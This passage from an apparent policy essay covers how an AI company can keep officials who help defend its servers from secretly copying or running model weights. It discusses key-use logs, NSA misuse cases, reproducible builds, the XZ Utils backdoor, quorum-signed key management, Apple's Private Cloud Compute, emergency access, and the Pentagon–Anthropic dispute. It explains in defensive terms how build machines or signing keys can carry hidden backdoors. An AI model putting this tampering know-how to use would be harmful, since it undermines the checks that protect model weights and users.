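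Records of key requests also take up little space. At 10 kilobytes per record, daily key requests from 12,500 servers would take up about 46 gigabytes a year, a tiny fraction of the space that the weights need. Mandiant warns that many organisations delete logs after 90 days, which is too soon for investigating long intrusions. If an intrusion were discovered after 122 days, the records from its first month would be gone.

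### Twelve cases at the NSA

The NSA's surveillance systems offer some evidence about access that an organisation logs but does not block. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) listed 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused these systems. In at least eight, the person had looked up or listened in on a current or former partner.

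| How the case came to light | Cases | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Audits or log reviews | 4 | Four days in one case, within the same year in the others |
| Polygraph (lie-detector) tests, including an admission before one | 3 | About seven years, about two years, and one not stated |
| Other admissions by the employee | 2 | Within the same year |
| A tip from another government employee | 1 | About five years after the misuse began |
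| Not stated | 2 | Up to two years in one case, not stated in the other |

In 2004, one employee searched for his own home number and his girlfriend's. The system blocked the first search because the number belonged to an American, but it allowed the second, and he viewed records of her calls. He disclosed this in 2011, before a polygraph test. If the system logged the search, nobody acted on the record for seven years.

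Among the cases with dates, the fastest discovery came from a log review. A member of the military searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and reviewers found the searches four days later. He testified that he had received no information from them. One server in the earlier example could generate about 1.7 billion tokens in four days.

Seven of the 12 people retired or resigned before the agency disciplined them. The four caught through log reviews all received penalties, ranging from a written reprimand to a loss of rank. Three of those four were in the military, where people cannot simply resign, so this may not mean that logs lead to quicker discipline.

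The letter covers only detected cases, so it cannot show how well the logs worked. Log reviews found a third of these cases. If another 100 had gone undetected, the reviews would have caught fewer than 4% of the total. The letter also doesn't say how many staff had access or how many searches they made. All 12 people acted for their own reasons, so their cases don't show what happens when an agency orders the misuse and employs the reviewers.

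### Whether logs reveal too much

The company and the NSA both have reasons to object to detailed logs. Customers put trade secrets and medical details into prompts, and a central store of those prompts would be a valuable target for the spies the officials are there to stop. Logs could also expose the agency's secrets. NIST's control AU-6(8) calls for analysing the full text of administrators' commands on a separate system. If an official is searching for a foreign service's hidden programs, a company employee who reads those commands could learn what the NSA knows how to find.

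The company can detect unauthorised copies of the model without recording customers' questions or the agency's search methods. NIST requires an audit record to include the type of event, the time, the place, the source, the outcome and the identities involved. The list does not include the text of prompts or commands, and NIST warns that recording inputs can expose personal information. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a key request contains the server's attestation and, usually, an encrypted copy of the key, but no customer questions or agency search methods.

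Key-use records still show how many servers run a model and when the company starts more, which a competitor might like to know. An auditor who holds only the root of a Merkle tree of the records learns almost none of this, and can ask to see a particular entry if there is a dispute.

Key-use records are not enough to show what an official did on a server that already had the key. To find out, the company may need a log with the full text of the official's commands. It could encrypt the log and split the key to that log among itself, the agency and an outside auditor with a security clearance, so that any two of them could open it. The company could then not read about the agency's methods on its own, and the agency could not block an investigation of its staff by withholding its share of the key.

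## Who can change the controls: software updates, emergency access and legal orders

A sealed server rejects an official who has no account because its software checks for one, and the KMS rejects requests from the official's own server because of its policy. Somebody can change that software and that policy, and somebody can also change any further system that controls those changes.

| Control | A small change that defeats it | Who can usually make the change |
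|---|---|---|
| List of authorised callers | Adding one account | Staff who run the account service |
| Program in the TEE | Removing the check on callers | Its developers, and whoever runs the build machines |
| Key-release policy | Approving one more measurement | Administrators of the KMS |
| Software of the KMS | Skipping the policy check | Whoever signs its updates |
| List of approvers | Appointing a few friends | Whoever administers the list |
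| Firmware of the chips | Signing false measurements | The chip maker |

Officials do not need any of these powers for defensive work, so a company can withhold all of them from its defenders. Withholding them from a government is much harder, because a government can give orders to the people who hold them.

The company could try to end the regress by making the software impossible to change, for instance by destroying the key that signs updates. The company could then never repair a flaw, and an official who found one could exploit it for as long as the model ran. The company would still have copies of the weights on its research machines, which the software would not protect.

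### Who builds the software

A build machine turns a program's human-readable source code into the file that runs in the TEE, and the hardware measures only that file. Whoever controls the build machine can therefore add something that no reader of the source code will see. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if any one party controls the build, the other parties lose their assurance about what the program does. If a company lets an agency maintain a build machine, an official with administrator's rights there could put a back door into the next approved version, even though the machine holds no weights.

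A *reproducible build* always produces the same file, byte for byte, from the same source code. The company and an outside auditor can each build the program on their own machines and compare the measurements. If the measurements differ, someone may have tampered with one of the builds.

Ordinary builds often fail this comparison for harmless reasons, such as a tool writing the current time into the file. The company has to eliminate every such difference when it compiles the program, bundles it with the other software it needs, and packages the bundle for the TEE. Where it can't, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that auditors use analysis tools to compare the finished file with the source code.

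A matching build shows that the file came from the source code, but that code may itself be harmful. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. A contributor who had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust hid most of the back door in test files in the public source code, where it went unnoticed for about a month. He put the script that activated it only in the release packages. Comparing builds could have exposed the script, but finding the rest would have required a suspicious reader to examine the test files.

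The build tools can also be compromised. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a back door that appears in no source code. If the company and the auditor both download the same compromised compiler, their builds will match even though both can contain the back door. The auditor can reduce this risk by using a second, unrelated compiler to rebuild the first from its source code.

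### Signatures, waiting periods and public logs

The KMS can reject a new version of the program until both the company and an outside auditor have signed it. The auditor should sign only after reading the changes and reproducing the build. This stops an official who has taken over the company's build machines, and it means that a legal order to the company alone is not enough to change the program.

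The KMS might ignore a new measurement for seven days after the company announces it, which gives people time to object to a hurried or coerced approval before it takes effect. Removing an old measurement should take effect immediately, because it can only stop servers from getting the key. If the company discovers a serious flaw, it can withdraw the flawed version within minutes, but it may then have to keep the model offline until the waiting period for the repaired version ends. The company could allow a shorter wait when more auditors sign.

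The company can also record the measurement of every version in a public tamper-evident log and have the KMS reject any version that is missing from it. Anyone who wants to use altered software must then leave a permanent public record. The company doesn't have to publish the program itself, and no one can learn anything useful about the code from its measurement.

The KMS enforces all these rules, so its own updates need the same protection. Google built such protection into a security chip in its Pixel 2 phone, released in 2017. The chip checks the owner's password and guards the keys to the owner's data. Google signs the chip's firmware, but the chip installs an update only if someone enters the password. Forcing an update without the password erases the keys. A dishonest Google employee with the signing key therefore can't use it to unlock a stolen phone.

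An AI company could build its KMS along these lines, requiring a quorum's approval instead of a password. If the engineers who sign updates were ordered to change the KMS without that approval, their update would either fail or leave the KMS with no keys. The quorum or whoever holds the backup of the key could still give in to pressure.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used several of these methods in Private Cloud Compute, a large public service it announced in June 2024. The service runs AI models for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple promised that its own staff would be unable to read the requests.

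The servers have no remote login or interactive debugging tools, even for engineers dealing with an outage. Staff can see only the kinds of logs and measurements that Apple specified and reviewed in advance. Before a phone sends a request, it encrypts the request for particular servers and checks that each has attested to running software listed in a public log. If Apple started a server with unlisted software, phones would not send requests to it.

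Apple later released tools that let anyone examine the software. With these, outside researchers can:

- check that nobody has altered or removed old entries in the log
- download the software and confirm that its measurement matches the log
- run it in a virtual machine on a Mac and test it with a small model
- read the source code of some of the components that matter most for security.

Researchers cannot rebuild the whole system from source code, because Apple has published only some of the code. They also run their tests on their own computers, so they have to trust attestations from chips that Apple designed and certified to know that Apple's servers run the same software. Before sealing the servers, Apple photographs their components in detail, and an outside observer monitors part of this process.

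Apple promised to publish each version of the software within 90 days of listing it in the log, so a harmful version could serve requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it. That delay may be acceptable for a service where each request puts only one person's data at risk. It would be far too long for model weights, because a harmful version would need to receive the key only once to expose them. An AI company should therefore finish the review before its KMS accepts the software.

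The biggest difference is where the check takes place. Apple's check runs on hundreds of millions of other people's phones, and Apple would have to send those phones an update to remove it. A KMS is a single system that the AI company controls. The company could gain Apple's advantage by using threshold decryption and having each key-holder's own machine confirm that the software is in the log before helping to decrypt.

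### Emergency access

Such rules are hardest to follow during an attack. Officials who believe a foreign state is inside the network will not want to wait seven days for an auditor, and they may be right. Many organisations therefore have an emergency access procedure that suspends the normal limits during a crisis.

The company can restart its systems if someone misuses an emergency power that can only stop them, but it cannot take back a copy of the weights if someone misuses a power to decrypt them.

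The case for the second power depends on whether any plausible emergency requires it.

| Emergency | Response | Does it require decrypting the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder is copying files from the servers | Cut the outbound connections | No |
| An intruder controls the login system | Cancel tokens and disable accounts | No |
| The company's own administrators are the attackers | Shut the servers down until trusted staff arrive | No |
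| Someone has stolen the key to the weights | Disable the key and re-encrypt the weights with a new one | Yes, but an approved program can do it inside a TEE |
| A fire destroys the KMS | Restore the key from its backup | Yes, with the approval of the company's key-holders |
| The service fails while hospitals or troops depend on it | Switch to a standby copy | Yes, but only by the usual approved software |
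| A malicious program may be hiding inside a TEE | Stop the server, then run the same software with a harmless model | Possibly, if the program acts only when the real weights are present |
| Defenders need the model's help to analyse the attack | Open a temporary account on a working copy | No, beyond what the model needs to run |

The hidden program is the best argument for giving officials the power to decrypt. A TEE blocks debugging tools, so to watch the program run, investigators would need a special version of the software that exposes the weights. Company staff could run that version on an isolated machine while officials advised them. This is slower than letting officials run it themselves, but the server has already been stopped and is no longer doing damage.

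Defenders may ask for the model's help more often in future, as attackers use AI themselves, but this is the access that exclusion denies them. A temporary account is a much smaller concession than a key, because the company can see their questions, limit the number and close the account afterwards.

None of these emergencies requires a government defender to be able to decrypt the weights. Some require the company to be able to, and several mean a longer outage. A company that cannot accept a longer outage should prepare standby systems.

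It also matters who decides that there is an emergency. Officials may say that the evidence is secret, leaving the company unable to check it. Even courts can disagree about urgency, as they did after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had shown no urgency that justified acting before the company could respond. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the other designation. It accepted that the matter was urgent and noted that war with Iran had begun within days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A wrong decision about urgency is easier to correct if the emergency power can only stop systems.

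### Two orders to Apple

A government that wants access can order the people in charge of the controls to change them, as the American and British governments both tried to do with Apple.

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino two months earlier. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it forced a delay between guesses. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the phone's software without these protections. The FBI couldn't install its own version because the phone accepted only software signed by Apple. The Justice Department said in a later filing that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead if it preferred.

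Apple fought the order, arguing that a court could not make it weaken its own product. In late March the government dropped the case because an outside firm had found another way into the phone. No higher court settled the question. A judge in New York had meanwhile refused a similar request in a drug case.

The British order concerns Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps the keys to a customer's online backup only on the customer's own devices. Apple therefore cannot open these backups, even under a court order. In early 2025 the government secretly gave Apple a *technical capability notice*. Such a notice compels a company to change its services so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers, as the campaign group Liberty (2026) explains. Apple responded by withdrawing the feature in Britain.

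The government dropped its first demand, which also covered American users, after objections from Washington. It then issued a narrower notice for users in Britain, and Apple brought a new legal challenge (Singh, *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*). On 19 November 2026, a tribunal confirmed for the first time that Apple had received a notice. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful and will hold a hearing in the first half of 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice only requires Apple to "maintain the ability" to help the police and intelligence agencies.

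Both governments went to Apple, which could change the system. In 2016 Apple could still help the FBI get into a locked phone by signing new software for it. By 2025 Apple had designed a feature that left it unable to open the backups, and the British government objected to that design. If an AI company makes itself unable to let an agency in, a government may likewise order it to restore that ability.

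The company could require a signature from an auditor in another country, whom the company's own government cannot easily compel. American pressure on Britain suggests that a second government can affect the outcome. But an American agency would probably see a foreign signatory as a security risk, and the auditor's government could also give the auditor orders.

### No off switch for the company

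The American government worries that the companies that make its AI models could change them or switch them off, which is its own version of the regress. Section 2(c) of the White House memorandum that offers the security partnerships directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which national security staff depend, or to alter it in any important way. Agencies are to achieve this through contract terms "or other means".

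The clause ends with the words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", which could apply to every item or only to alterations. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies them to every item, which would allow a company to disable a system with prior approval. On either reading, the standard covers what a company is able to do, not only what it has promised. The government wants to keep companies out of its systems in much the same sense that a company might want to keep government defenders out of its own.

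In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sums up the memo's demand as no "kill switches" and links it to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He thinks the memo leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what the government may do with a model.

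That dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's demand. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The Pentagon went on to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that Hegseth's two threats amounted to calling the company both a danger and indispensable.

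According to the court record, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, on its partners' platforms since March 2025. After supplying the model, Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Only a contract kept the Pentagon from the two forbidden uses. The Pentagon could therefore run the model whether or not Anthropic agreed, and it could do so as a customer, without defending any of Anthropic's servers.

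The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It later dropped the claim that the company had a back door into deployed models. In August the California court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, which it read as requiring no malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that it was enough for the majority that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

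The appeals court's reasoning could lead to penalties for companies that keep sole control of a KMS, because that control lets them prevent the government from using a model. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that companies will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects those policies to become contract requirements.

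### Access as a customer and access as a defender

A company can reduce the conflict by separating the government's role as a customer from its role as a defender. An agency could have its own copy of a model on its own machines, with keys that the company cannot revoke. It would also help protect the company's other systems, but without an account, a key or a permit to start anything on them. Section 2(c) would then apply to the agency's machines, and the agency would be excluded from running models on the company's other systems.

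The agency's copy will fall behind newer versions. Each new version of Claude is a separately trained model that replaces the old one, so the agency needs the company's cooperation to get it. In June 2026 some NSA analysts lost access to Anthropic's new Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under previous arrangements, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. They lost access because the administration had put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, which forced the company to pull back their release, not because of a dispute over terms. Section 2(c) would not have prevented this, because it restricts companies and adversaries, not the government.

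For routine work, a government that can buy a model, or compel a company to supply it, probably has little reason to misuse a defender's access. The Pentagon didn't need covert access to Anthropic's data centres when it already had Claude Gov. Even after the designation, officials kept negotiating with the company and agencies began to use its newer Mythos model.

An agency might still want a model that the company hasn't released, or a version without guardrails. It might want to avoid a court case that it could lose, as the government lost one in California. A small group of officials might want to use a model without their superiors, Congress or the courts finding out, so a contract or a formal order would defeat their purpose. People who study AI-enabled coups worry most about this danger.

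If an agency's defenders cannot run the model, the agency must ask for an account, a signature or a key from somebody who can refuse, demand the order in writing or go to court. Anthropic did refuse, and the dispute was public. Technical measures cannot guarantee that the company will win such a dispute, but without them it might never learn about a use of the model that it would have opposed.

The people who have to cooperate may not be free to tell anyone. British officials refused for almost two years to confirm that Apple had received a notice. According to Crowell & Moring, a US executive order of 20 November 2026 requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that the executive considers privileged. An AI company with a government contract could find it harder to complain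 to Congress about an agency that defends its servers.

A public software log can reveal a new version of the company's software even if a legal order forbids the company to explain it. If the key-holders' machines reject any software missing from the log, the company must list the new version before using it. Outsiders will then see an entry that the auditors haven't signed or that nobody will discuss.
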